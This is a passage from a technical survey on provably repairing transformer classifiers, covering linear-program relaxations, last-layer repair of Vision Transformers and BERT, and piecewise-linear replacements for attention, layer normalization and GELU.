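Both factors on the right are unknown. Freezing the later weights, as PREPARED does, doesn't help, because neither factor is a weight. As with the three-position head, averaging two solutions shows that no set of linear inequalities can describe this condition exactly. The combinations $\overline q=2,\overline k=0,\overline s=0$ and $\overline q=0,\overline k=2,\overline s=0$ both satisfy it, but their average, $\overline q=\overline k=1,\overline s=0$, does not.

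The product causes no trouble if one factor has known limits. Suppose a repair edits only the value matrix of an attention layer. The attention weights then have a constant range, from $\alpha_l$ to $\alpha_u$, which a verifier can compute. The upper bound on an attention weight times a value only has to exceed four products,

$$\alpha_l\underline v,\qquad \alpha_l\overline v,\qquad \alpha_u\underline v,\qquad \alpha_u\overline v,$$

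and all four are linear in the unknowns. These constraints do ignore the fact that the attention weights add up to 1.

Editing only the query matrix is also possible, since the keys and values then have constant ranges. With two positions, the second attention weight is the sigmoid of the difference between the scores, so PREPARED's sigmoid constraints apply. With $n$ positions, the logarithm of the sum of the other scores' exponentials replaces the single other score. This logarithm is at least as large as each of the other scores and exceeds the largest by at most $\log(n-1)$. The resulting constraints are linear and sound but very loose for long sequences. With 100 positions, $\log 99$ is about 4.6, so the bound on the ratio between attention weights can be off by a factor of 99.

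### Limiting the size of the edit

If the edit affects both factors, limiting its size restores constant bounds. Suppose a query $q$ and a key $k$ both equal 1, the repair may change each by at most $\rho$, and their product must be at least 2. The smallest repair raises both to about 1.41, a total change of 0.83. Let $u=1+\rho$ be the largest value that either can reach. One of the lower McCormick planes then gives

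$$qk\ge uq+uk-u^2.$$

An LP can require the right-hand side to be at least 2, which means $q+k\ge u+2/u$. The other lower plane gives no better repair in these cases.

| Limit on each change | Total change the LP makes |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | No repair exists |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 9.18 |

If the limit is too small, it excludes every repair, but if it is too large, the plane is loose and the LP changes the weights far more than necessary. With a limit of 10 for each parameter, which Tao and Thakur used, the total change is eleven times as large as it needs to be.

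In a real attention head, the relaxation is useful only if weight changes are limited to tiny amounts. The absolute values of a normalized vector with 768 entries, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ add up to at most 768. If a repair may change each query and key weight by up to 0.0001, each query and key entry can move by up to 0.077 in either direction. For a head with 64-entry queries and keys, the McCormick planes then leave an uncertainty of about 0.09 in each score. Raising the limit to 0.001 increases this uncertainty a hundredfold, to 9.4, which becomes a factor of about 12,000 after exponentiation. These figures are for a single known input, and a region of inputs would add more uncertainty.

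A repair could instead take many small steps, solving a new LP around the latest weights each time. Only the last network would have to meet the requirement. But, like fine-tuning, this process might never reach a network that does.

Constant ranges also let us use the verifiers' tighter relaxations again. For example, Kern and colleagues' method needs only the range of a neuron's input and either a Lipschitz constant for the activation function or a list of its critical points.

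Layer normalization limits each normalized entry to $\sqrt{d-1}$ whatever the earlier weights are, so it provides constant bounds without any limit on the edit. But changing those weights cannot improve the bounds. An LP that used only these bounds could repair the network only by changing the biases after the normalization. When Tao and Thakur edited a BERT classifier, they avoided all of these operations by changing only its last layer.

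## Repairing only the layers near the output

Attention, layer normalization and GELU obstruct an LP only when their inputs depend on the unknown weights. A repair that changes only the final linear layer avoids this, because the frozen earlier layers turn each listed input into a vector of known numbers, whatever functions they contain.

### An exact LP for the last layer

Let $v$ be the vector that enters the last layer for one listed input. The last layer has a weight matrix $W$, with one column for each label, and a bias vector $b$. If the correct label is $l$, the new weights must satisfy

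$$y=vW+b,\qquad y_l>y_i\ \text{ for every other label } i.$$

All of these inequalities are linear in $W$ and $b$, so they need no relaxation and no fixed activation pattern. The LP includes them for every listed input and minimizes the change to the weights. Solving it either finds the smallest repair of the last layer or proves that none exists. Nawas and colleagues still call their method incomplete, because a network with no last-layer repair may be repairable by changing earlier layers.

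Changing only the last layer can't repair the network when no linear layer maps the prefix's outputs to the right labels. Suppose $v$ is a single number, and three images with $v=0$, 1 and 2 should get the labels cat, dog and cat. The cat score minus the dog score is linear in $v$. If it is positive at 0 and 2, it is also positive at 1, so no choice of last-layer weights labels all three images correctly.

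Small repair sets rarely have this problem. A linear function of 768 numbers, plus a constant, can take any chosen values at up to 769 points if the points are affinely independent. The Vision Transformer ViT-B/16 has final vectors of length 768, so a linear output layer can give 769 images almost any labels. Nawas and colleagues repaired 2,000 images on it and up to 10,000 on two other Vision Transformers. The number of unknowns can't explain these successes, so the frozen layers must already have separated most of the classes, even on images that the network got wrong.

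### Changing only the labels in the repair set

The standard LP is exact but large. ViT-B/16 classifies images into ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so its last layer has 769,000 weights and biases. A repair set of 700 images adds 699,300 inequalities, each involving the weights of two labels.

Nawas and colleagues' tool, PRoViT, reduces the problem by editing only the columns for labels that occur in the repair set. The other labels' scores don't change, so they are constants in the LP. For each image, the correct label's new score must exceed the new scores of the other edited labels and the highest score in the original output. With 700 images from 14 labels, this leaves 10,766 unknowns and 9,800 inequalities.

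The reduced LP has a solution whenever the standard one does. Keeping the standard solution's columns for the edited labels and adding the same large constant to their biases gives a solution to the reduced LP. The constant preserves the order among the edited labels and, if large enough, lifts them above every unedited label on all the listed images. Such a repair would also assign many unrelated images to the edited labels, so the network's accuracy depends on the LP finding a much smaller change.

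The reduced repair can be larger than the standard one. Suppose $v=(1,2)$, label A scores 3, and the correct label B scores 2. If the objective is to minimize the largest change to any single parameter, the standard LP can make the scores equal by raising B's weights and bias by 0.125 each and lowering A's by the same amount. If only B's weights and bias may change, each must rise by 0.25.

PRoViT's comparison with the original output is also stricter than necessary. Suppose the repair set contains street signs and traffic lights, and the network gives one street sign a score of 4 for "street sign" and 5 for "traffic light". Lowering the "traffic light" score to 3 would correct the answer, but the published constraint requires the "street sign" score to rise above 5. If the network already labels an image correctly, the constraint requires its winning score to rise further. The proof of soundness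 would still hold if the constraint used only the highest score among the unedited labels for comparison.

### Thousands of images in minutes

Nawas and colleagues compared the two LPs on ViT-B/16, using photographs with artificial fog or extra brightness. They measured drawdown on the standard ImageNet validation set, on which the network was 81.1% accurate. Negative drawdown means accuracy improved.

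| Images | Labels | Time, standard LP | Time, reduced LP | Drawdown, standard LP | Drawdown, reduced LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1,580 s | 17 s | 0.000% | −0.002% |
| 400 | 8 | 9,725 s | 139 s | −0.006% | −0.010% |
| 700 | 14 | 28,115 s | 261 s | 0.028% | 0.024% |
| 800 | 16 | Out of memory | 304 s | – | 0.024% |
| 2,000 | 40 | Out of memory | 1,423 s | – | 0.120% |

With 700 images, the reduced LP was 107 times as fast and did no more damage. After the 2,000-image repair, accuracy on other foggy or brightened photographs with the same labels was 11.7 percentage points higher.

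The speed depends on the repair set having few labels. In another test, with 2,000 images from 400 labels, the reduced LP took 42 hours on a larger Vision Transformer, ViT-L/32, even on a computer with 1.5 terabytes of memory. If the repair set contains every label, the reduced LP has as many unknowns as the standard one.

PRoViT also has a version that fine-tunes the last layer until every listed image is correct. A third version runs one round of this fine-tuning and then uses the LP to correct the images that are still wrong. With 10,000 images from 20 labels on ViT-L/32, the LP alone had 0.02% drawdown and 31.7% generalization, while fine-tuning alone had 3.2% and 36.2%. The combination had 0.7% drawdown and 37.8% generalization.

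Fine-tuning every layer did far more damage. Using it to repair 2,000 images from four labels lowered ViT-L/32's accuracy from 77.0% to about 0.2%, probably because the network learned to answer with only those labels. The LP used the same images with almost no drawdown, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but fine-tuning every layer is a weak baseline. In earlier experiments, Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried a gentler kind of fine-tuning, which changes one layer, penalizes large changes and stops when accuracy on a held-out quarter of the repair set begins to fall. This method can leave some listed failures uncorrected.

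Nawas and colleagues' tests could also miss some errors that a repair introduces. They measured generalization only on weather-damaged images of the repaired labels, and drawdown only on ordinary images. A repair that made the network label too many foggy scenes "traffic light" would do well on the first measure and might barely affect the second. Testing on foggy images with other labels would reveal the problem.

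### Poor results on convolutional networks

A last-layer LP is exact for any network with a linear head, but the damage it does varies. Nawas and colleagues repaired two Vision Transformers and two convolutional networks on the same 2,000 images. Each cell lists drawdown, then generalization.

| Network | LP | Fine-tuning the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | 0.01%, 43.8% | 0.22%, 53.4% |
| DeiT | −0.01%, 44.8% | 0.28%, 54.3% |
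| ResNet152 | 11.3%, 52.9% | 77.9%, 56.6% |
| VGG19 | 1.0%, 50.1% | 56.0%, 52.9% |

They conclude that last-layer repair suits Vision Transformers and not the other designs. The table supports this for fine-tuning. For the LP, it is clear only on ResNet152, where drawdown rose to about 21% for larger repair sets, while on VGG19 drawdown never exceeded 1.9%.

Nawas and colleagues leave the cause to future work. It might matter that ResNet152's final vectors contain no negative numbers. Raising a weight therefore never lowers a label's score on any image, and raises it on every image where the entry it multiplies is positive. A Vision Transformer's final normalization produces entries of both signs, so the same change raises the score on some images and lowers it on others. No experiment has tested this explanation. A shortage of unknowns is not the cause, because ResNet152's final vectors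 are longer than those of the Vision Transformers.

Last-layer repair changes nothing the network has learned about recognizing shapes and scenes. *Model Editing for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2025) found that attention layers influence a vision transformer's predictions more than feed-forward layers do. If attention has discarded the detail that separates two images, their final vectors will be nearly equal, and giving them different labels would require a very large change to the last layer.

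### One layer further back

WARP, the tool that Hsu and colleagues released in April 2026, edits the extra dense layer that comes before the final matrix in classifiers based on BERT and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. The final matrix stays fixed. For a known vector $v$, the logit gap between two classes is

$$g(W)=w\cdot\sigma(Wv+b)+\text{constant},$$

where $W$ is now the dense layer's weight matrix, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights in the final matrix. The activation function is ReLU in DistilBERT and tanh in BERT. Neither attention nor layer normalization appears in the formula, because both come before the edited weights.

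WARP replaces the gap with its tangent at the current weights:

$$g(W+\Delta W)\approx g(W)+\big(w\odot\sigma'(Wv+b)\big)\cdot(\Delta W\,v).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the change $\Delta W$. WARP requires this side to be at least 1 for every example in the repair set and at least 0.3 for every example in a "remain set" of correct answers to preserve. It then minimizes a quadratic objective under these linear constraints. Because the objective is convex, this quadratic program can be solved in polynomial time. To keep the problem small, WARP allows changes along only two directions in the layer's output.

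Solving once may not be enough, because the tangent is only an approximation. Suppose the gap is $4\tanh(w)-2$, where the single weight $w$ starts at 0, and the gap must reach 1. The tangent reaches 1 at $w=0.75$, but the true gap there is 0.54. Solving again from that point brings the gap to 0.95, and a third round brings it to 0.999. WARP repeats the process until the true gap reaches 1 for every repair example, up to 300 rounds. In the main experiments it needed four to six rounds.

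The repair guarantee comes from this final check, because the algorithm stops successfully only when the real network gives every listed example the required gap. Fine-tuning until every listed answer is right gives the same kind of guarantee. The quadratic program makes success more likely and limits the damage, but the approximation proves nothing about the real network.

The guarantee for the remain set is weaker, because the stopping rule doesn't check those examples. On sentiment classification (SST-2), 798 of 800 examples met the 0.3 margin for DistilBERT and 786 of 800 did for BERT. Hsu and colleagues ran the repaired networks and confirmed that all 1,600 answers were still correct. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one text follows from another, all 200 examples in the remain set met the margin for both models.

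DistilBERT's dense layer uses ReLU, so the repair could instead be written as an exact LP using the activation-pattern inequalities of Tao and colleagues, although fixing the pattern might rule out some repairs. BERT's dense layer uses tanh, which has no linear pieces, so an LP would need a relaxation such as the one in PREPARED.

### How well the text repairs work

The repair sets contained between 47 and 108 sentences or sentence pairs that attackers had altered to fool the classifiers. Before the repair, a short round of fine-tuning made the gap more sensitive to the dense layer's weights, so the quadratic program was more likely to have a solution. Hsu and colleagues then chose repair examples that the fine-tuned model got wrong, and remain and general examples that it got right. General accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and any shortfall is the share of correct answers lost during the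 repair.

WARP and fine-tuning all layers both corrected 100% of the repair set in every case. LoRA, which trains a small low-rank change to the same dense layer, corrected 75.9% for DistilBERT and 91.9% for BERT on SST-2, and 62.7% and 45.5% on RTE. Each cell below lists general accuracy, then average accuracy on new examples of six kinds of attack.

| Task and model | WARP | All layers fine-tuned | LoRA |
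|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 91.4%, 69.0% | 93.6%, 50.2% | 97.5%, 56.7% |
| SST-2, BERT | 92.7%, 64.7% | 93.8%, 56.7% | 98.0%, 60.0% |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 83.8%, 44.1% | 80.8%, 36.3% | 97.0%, 32.3% |
| RTE, BERT | 86.2%, 47.9% | 87.4%, 40.1% | 99.0%, 40.6% |

WARP did best on new attacks in all four cases, but it lost between 7% and 16% of the answers in the general set. On RTE, its accuracy on new attacks stayed below 50%, the accuracy guessing would give if the two answers were equally common.

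Removing the remain set shows that a pointwise guarantee does not by itself protect accuracy on other inputs. WARP was still set up to correct every listed failure, but DistilBERT's general accuracy on SST-2 fell to 0.8%. Both tasks have two classes, and the model had misclassified every repair example, so it could correct them all by reversing every answer. The repaired model seems to have done almost exactly that. Its accuracy on new attacks was 79.5%. Before the quadratic program it was 20.9%, so a perfect reversal would score 79.1%.

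High accuracy on new attacks is therefore weak evidence of a good repair unless general accuracy is also high. With 800 remain examples, DistilBERT reached 91.4% and 69.0%, which a reversal could not achieve. Tripling the remain set to 2,400 raised general accuracy to 95.8% and lowered accuracy on new attacks to 64.3%.

Hsu and colleagues also certify a radius around each repaired vector within which the answer cannot change, as discussed below under conservative repairs.

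### Searching without a guarantee

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repairs a Vision Transformer without an LP or a quadratic program. It edits 472 weights, about 0.01% of those in the last block's feed-forward layer. It favors weights that strongly affect the output and the error, and that connect to neurons which behave differently on correctly and incorrectly classified images.

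RepTran then searches for new values by differential evolution. It keeps a population of candidate settings, combines them to make new ones, and retains those that score better. Candidates score higher for correct answers on both the images to repair and the images to preserve. Scoring a candidate only requires running the network with those settings, so the search works whatever functions the network contains.

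RepTran does not guarantee correct outputs, even for the images in its repair set. Its search stops after 50 rounds, or after 10 without improvement, even if the model still misclassifies some of the listed failures.

Ishimoto and colleagues tested repairs on unseen images with the same kind of error, such as one class mistaken for another. Across 18 sets of errors from two image collections, RepTran corrected an average of 74.7% of the errors, with a range of 14.4% to 95.2%, and made 1.5% of the previously correct answers wrong. Some test sets had only eight errors, so a single image could change the share corrected by 12.5 percentage points.

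They also compared RepTran with the three versions of PRoViT, but moved PRoViT's edits from the final linear layer to the feed-forward layer that RepTran edits. The version that combines fine-tuning with an LP corrected 5% more errors than RepTran, broke 20% fewer correct answers and took 51% longer. The version that uses only an LP exceeded the 30-minute limit on five of the nine sets from Tiny-ImageNet.

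These results don't measure PRoViT as Nawas and colleagues designed it. A final layer normalization follows the feed-forward layer, so the exactness of the last-layer LP doesn't carry over. The cone constraints derived earlier would account for this normalization for the second feed-forward matrix, but Ishimoto and colleagues didn't test them.

### Between the listed inputs

A pointwise repair guarantees nothing between the listed inputs, however long the list is. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) study edits meant to remove a skill, such as disabling a group of neurons, and prove that no finite set of tests can establish that the skill is gone from a whole region. The result covers any fixed testing procedure that uses only the network's outputs, even if it chooses each test based on earlier outputs. It doesn't cover random testing or methods that inspect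 the weights.

The proof hides the skill between the tests. Given any finite list of inputs, some interval along one coordinate contains none of them. Three ReLUs can produce a narrow peak inside that interval and exactly zero everywhere else:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c+w)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c-w),$$

where $c$ is the center of the peak and $w$ is half its width. In one constructed network, a grid of 40,401 inputs and 300 random ones all indicated that the skill was gone. An exact solver found it in a band 0.0006 wide. Ordinary training rarely produced such pockets. Uddin and colleagues found three among 160 small networks with four or five inputs, and none among 160 with two or three.

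They also used bound propagation to certify edits over continuous regions on a small transformer with standard softmax and layer normalization. Like other verifiers, their method needs known weights, and a last-layer LP or WARP could supply them.

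## Replacing the three parts with piecewise-linear ones

Editing near the output avoids attention, layer normalization and GELU. Another approach is to build or retrain the transformer without them, so that an exact LP might also repair earlier layers. Each part has a linear or piecewise-linear replacement, and most reduce accuracy only slightly.

### ReLU in place of GELU

The simplest swap is replacing GELU with ReLU. *SimA* (2022) tested this on a softmax-free version of DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer. Accuracy on ImageNet was 79.6% with ReLU and 79.8% with GELU.

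Replacing GELU with ReLU in a trained network without further training is riskier, because each neuron's output can shift by up to 0.17 and the later layers were trained on the original values. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024), which covers methods for running transformers on encrypted data, describes ReLU as too inaccurate a replacement for GELU.

Hardswish is a weaker choice for repair. Its formula is

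$$\mathrm{Hardswish}(x)=\frac{x\,\min(\max(x+3,0),6)}{6},$$

which is quadratic between −3 and 3, where most inputs are likely to fall.

### Sparsemax and ReLU attention

Sparsemax turns scores into attention weights by subtracting a threshold and replacing negative results with zero:

$$\alpha_j=\max(s_j-\tau,\,0),$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. Scores of 0 and 0.5 give $\tau=-0.25$ and weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Scores of 0 and 1.1 give $\tau=0.1$ and weights of 0 and 1, whereas softmax would give 0.25 and 0.75.

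*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), which introduced the function, shows that it is piecewise linear. If $S$ is the set of positions with positive weight, then

$$\tau=\frac{\sum_{j\in S}s_j-1}{|S|},$$

which is linear in the scores as long as $S$ stays the same. Linear inequalities can keep it the same by requiring $s_j\ge\tau$ inside $S$ and $s_j\le\tau$ outside it. Sparsemax therefore meets APRNN's three conditions as a function of the scores, with $S$ as the activation pattern. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) describes a wider family of such functions, called entmax, but its other members are curved.

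ReLU attention is simpler still. Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, used

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(s_{ij})}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of positions. The weights no longer add up to 1, so the head's output is no longer an average of the values. Dividing by $n$ is harmless for an LP because $n$ is a constant, and it proved important for accuracy. On ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, small to large Vision Transformers with ReLU attention matched or came close to the accuracy of softmax models trained with the same amount of computation.

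*Interpret Vision Transformers as ConvNets with Dynamic Convolutions* (2023) compared softmax with scaled ReLU in four versions of DeiT-S. Scaled ReLU was 0.50 and 0.03 percentage points worse in two of them, and 0.07 and 0.11 points better in the other two.

Some softmax-free designs still use division elsewhere. Wortsman and colleagues applied layer normalization to the queries and keys in their main experiments. Removing it made little difference to their small models, though they warn that it may matter in larger ones. *SimA* divides queries and keys by the sum of their absolute values, and training failed every time without this step.

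### Layer normalization without the division

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalization layer with a function they call Dynamic Tanh:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(ax)+\beta,$$

where $a$ is a single learned number. They had noticed that layer normalization in trained networks leaves most entries almost in proportion and squashes extreme ones, much as tanh does. ViT-B, a mid-sized Vision Transformer, reached 82.5% on ImageNet with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3% with layer normalization. In language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the final training loss rose by at most 0.01.

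Dynamic Tanh removes the division and treats each entry separately, but tanh is curved, so the network is still not piecewise linear. However, PREPARED has linear constraints for tanh but none for layer normalization.

Clipping, the piecewise-linear version, leaves $ax$ unchanged between −1 and 1 and replaces anything outside that range with the nearer limit. Zhu and colleagues measured 82.2% for ViT-B with clipping. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, added a learned shift to the input and reached 82.3%, the same as layer normalization. Both results are for image models, so they don't establish that clipping works for language.

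Clipping also gives verifiers tighter bounds. Before multiplication by $\gamma$, each output lies between −1 and 1, compared with −27.7 and 27.7 for layer normalization over 768 entries.

With neither clipping nor tanh, the layer is just a multiplication by $a$, which is linear. When Zhu and colleagues trained ViT-B this way from the start, it reached 61.0% and then diverged. A linear replacement can still work if it comes late in training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, took trained GPT-2 models and replaced the standard deviation with a constant, its average over a batch of text:

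$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sigma_{\text{avg}}}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

Removing all the divisions at once ruined the model, so they removed one at a time and fine-tuned after each step.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) instead fades out all the chosen normalization layers together. Each layer outputs $g$ times the normalized vector plus $1-g$ times a linear rescaling of its input, and the gate $g$ falls gradually from 1 to 0. Once $g$ reaches 0, the neighboring weight matrices can absorb the rescaling.

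The table gives each model's loss on web text after fine-tuning. A rise of 0.03 means the geometric average of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token is about 3% lower.

| GPT-2 model | Normalization kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All but the last removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
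| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

On The Pile, a more varied text collection, the GPT-2 XL model of Baroni and colleagues had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a few sequences caused almost all of the increase. This may happen because a fixed divisor doesn't shrink unusually large vectors. The fully normalization-free XL model of Kanavalau and colleagues had a loss of 2.65 on the same collection.

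Kanavalau and colleagues found that the last normalization was the hardest to remove. Without it, training can lower the loss on correct answers by enlarging the final vector, so the scores keep growing. They prevented this with a penalty that keeps the vector near a fixed size. For repair, the last normalization may not need replacing, because an RMSNorm before a bias-free linear head doesn't affect which token scores highest.

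### The products remain

After all three swaps, attention still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. If each position holds one number, a head with ReLU attention computes

$$o_i=\frac{w_Ow_V}{n}\sum_j\mathrm{ReLU}(w_Qw_K\,x_ix_j)\,x_j.$$

With a fixed activation pattern, ReLU attention is a cubic polynomial in the inputs. Sparsemax attention is cubic too, because its weights are linear in the scores and the scores are quadratic in the inputs. Each further block can triple the degree, so 12 blocks can reach degree $3^{12}=531{,}441$. The boundaries between the pieces are also curved, because a ReLU in the attention switches where a quadratic score equals zero.

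Checking corners fails even when no ReLU switches. Take two positions with all four weights equal to 1, fix $x_1=1$ and let $x_2$ range from 0 to 2. The head's output is $o_1=\tfrac12(1+x_2^2)$. If the network then subtracts $x_2$, the result is

$$y=\tfrac12(x_2-1)^2.$$

Suppose $y$ must be at least 0.25. It is 0.5 at both ends of the interval but 0 in the middle.

The NP-hardness result of Ataei also extends to sparsemax and ReLU attention. Its proof uses the score between two tokens to encode the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The proof requires the head's output to rise with that score, and with suitable scaling this also holds for sparsemax and ReLU attention.

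The swaps do help with pointwise repair. In the last block, the vectors that enter attention are known for each listed input. If only the query matrix is unknown, the scores are linear in it. Fixing the activation pattern makes the attention weights linear in it too, and these weights multiply known values. Every later step is linear or piecewise linear, so APRNN's approach would give an exact LP. The same holds for any other single matrix in the last block.

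This extension follows from the formulas, but no published experiment supports it. It also reaches back only as far as the last block, because an edit to an earlier block changes the next block's queries, keys and values together, which brings back products of unknowns.

### What an exact verifier could handle

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) combines all three replacements and tries to verify the resulting network exactly. The network uses sparsemax attention, ReLU and layer normalization without the division. It takes ten time steps of 14 measurements each and warns when a car is about to leave its lane.

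They find the smallest change to the input that makes the network give a wrong answer by solving a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, a much harder kind of problem than an LP. Integer variables encode which ReLUs are on, how sparsemax sorts the scores and which positions get positive weight. The quadratic constraints come mainly from the products in attention.

The swaps did not reduce accuracy on this task. With one block, the modified network predicted the direction of departure correctly in 98.3% of cases, compared with 98.0% for the network with softmax and standard layer normalization. With two blocks, both versions scored about 98.5%.

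The verified network was tiny. It had one block, two heads with four entries each, eight hidden neurons in the feed-forward layer, and a reported total of about 1,600 neurons. Only the last of the ten time steps could change. Even so, the program had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables and 700 quadratic constraints. On five test inputs, the solver took an average of 2,367 seconds, and some runs reached the one-hour limit. Tighter bounds on sparsemax and a search that moved outwards from the original input cut the average to 223 seconds. By comparison, GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with 12 heads of 64 entries.

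Liao and colleagues also replaced attention with another feed-forward layer, which removed the quadratic constraints and left a mixed-integer linear program. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.5%, but the new networks were provably robust to a small input change in all 100 test cases, compared with 69 of 100 for the transformers. Removing attention makes a network piecewise linear, but the task had ten time steps, so it gives little evidence of how much performance a language model would lose.

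Like bound propagation, these programs need known weights, so a region repair could use them only to check its proposals.

### Linear pieces with a proven error

A method can approximate each curved function with linear pieces and prove a limit on the error, leaving the original network unchanged. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) does this for networks that learn the shape of their activation functions. It writes each approximation as a sum of ReLUs plus an unknown error term within proven limits. A mixed-integer linear program can then verify the whole network, and any property it proves also holds for the original. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) similarly uses a proven limit on the error between activation functions and the polynomials that replace them.

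GELU is easy to approximate. Sixteen chords, each 0.5 wide, cover the range from −4 to 4 with an error of at most 0.025. Outside that range, ReLU matches GELU to within 0.00013. Halving the width of the chords divides the error inside the range by four.

Products can have linear pieces too, thanks to the identity

$$xy=\tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big].$$

Each square depends on one quantity, so chords can approximate it. With pieces of width $h$, the product's error is at most $h^2/16$. If all query and key entries lie between −1 and 1, pieces of width 0.25 give an error of at most 0.031 in a score that adds up 64 products. But a Vision Transformer with 197 positions needs about five million squares for the scores of a single head. Liu and colleagues similarly decided against keeping both planes on each side of every product, because the number of planes to track would grow exponentially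 as the bounds passed through the network.

The errors also grow from layer to layer. If each layer adds an error of at most $e$ and can multiply earlier errors by at most $K$, the total after $m$ layers is at most

$$e\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{m-1}).$$

A neuron with 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.02 gives a $K$ of about 20. If the error starts at GELU's 0.025, its limit is 0.525 after two layers and 10.5 after three. Real errors partly cancel, but a proof that adds up these limits must cover the worst case. Offsetting one extra layer would require linear pieces about 4.5 times as narrow.

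Attention can amplify errors in a similar way. If query and key entries are at most 1 in absolute value and each has an error of up to $\delta$, a score that sums 64 products and divides by 8 can be wrong by up to $16\delta+8\delta^2$. An error of 0.01 in each entry can become about 0.16 in the score, and an error of 0.1 can become 1.68.

In a pointwise repair, the accumulated error matters less, because running the original network on the listed inputs shows whether the repair worked. However, the LP has to keep every quantity on its current piece. If the pieces are 0.5 wide, a GELU input of 0.6 must stay between 0.5 and 1. Narrower pieces make the approximation more accurate but leave less room to change the weights.

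## Are the guaranteed repairs too conservative to be useful?

The standard last-layer LP for a finite list of inputs uses no bounds, so it isn't conservative, and such repairs barely reduce accuracy on Vision Transformers. A guarantee over a region depends on a verifier's bounds, which are usually wider than the true ranges. Loose bounds can leave the LP without a solution even when a repair exists, or force a larger edit than necessary, which may harm other inputs. They can also limit the guarantee to regions too small to be useful.

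### When two boxes overlap

Suppose a repair edits only a linear head, and two inputs need opposite labels. The frozen layers map them to hidden vectors that are 0.2 apart in the coordinate where they differ most. As each input varies within its region, every coordinate of its hidden vector moves by at most 0.02. The boxes of possible vectors are then 0.16 apart in that first coordinate, so a linear head can separate them.

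If the verifier overestimates the movement tenfold, each box extends 0.2 in every direction and the boxes overlap. A vector in the overlap would need both labels, so the LP has no solution. Editing several layers after the frozen prefix wouldn't help, because no function can give one vector two labels.

A smaller overestimate still allows a repair but requires larger weights. Suppose the difference between the two labels' scores must be at least 1 on one box and at most −1 on the other. If the bounds allow each entry to move by $r$, the absolute values of the weights in that difference must add up to at least $1/(0.1-r)$.

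| Overestimate | Movement allowed | Smallest total weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 12.5 |
| 2 times | 0.04 | 16.7 |
| 3 times | 0.06 | 25 |
| 4 times | 0.08 | 50 |
| 5 times or more | 0.10 or more | No repair |

Larger weights also magnify the differences between other hidden vectors, so they can change answers unrelated to the repair. When the LP has no solution, the user can't tell whether the head can't be repaired or the bounds are too loose. Linear bounds like those in ProF can sometimes separate regions whose boxes overlap, because they record how the entries vary together.

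### A region repair of BERT

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED, which treats the output bounds as variables in the LP, on a 12-layer BERT sentiment classifier with 84.07% accuracy. They required local robustness, meaning that the classifier's prediction must not change when each entry of a sentence's vectors changes by at most $\varepsilon$. They used DeepT, the zonotope verifier of Bonaert and colleagues, to compute the bounds on the frozen layers.

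Tao and Thakur used only the sentences that DeepT could process, which numbered 66 at a distance of $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and 26 at $\varepsilon=0.0005$. They compared PREPARED with APRNN and with DL2, the penalty-based training method, which ran with DeepT as a check.

| Method | Certified, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ | Accuracy | Time | Certified, $\varepsilon=0.0005$ | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
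| Before the edit | 60 of 66 | 84.07% | – | 24 or 25 of 26 | 84.07% | – |
| PREPARED | 66 of 66 | 83.52% | 981 s | 26 of 26 | 82.42% | 326 s |
| APRNN | 61 of 66 | 83.47% | 6 s | 23 of 26 | 81.32% | 5 s |
| DL2 with verifier | 52 of 66 | 82.97% | 12,108 s | 23 of 26 | 79.67% | 5,610 s |

Only PREPARED certified every sentence, and it kept the highest accuracy in both tests. But most of the sentences needed no repair. PREPARED gained six certificates at the smaller distance and one or two at the larger. (Tao and Thakur give the starting number as 24 in their text and 25 in their table.)

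The accuracy figures may also rest on few sentences. Six of the seven match a whole number of correct answers out of 182 sentences, to two decimal places, although Tao and Thakur describe the measurement as covering the full test set. If there were only 182 sentences, one PREPARED repair lost one correct answer and the other lost three, which is too few to rank the methods with confidence.

Tao and Thakur let PREPARED edit as far back as the third-last layer, but the edits they report changed only the last layer. Attention, layer normalization and the activation functions therefore affected the LP only through DeepT's bounds. The BERT network came from Bonaert and colleagues' experiments, which *GaLileo* cites as a precedent for removing the division from layer normalization, so it probably lacked that division too.

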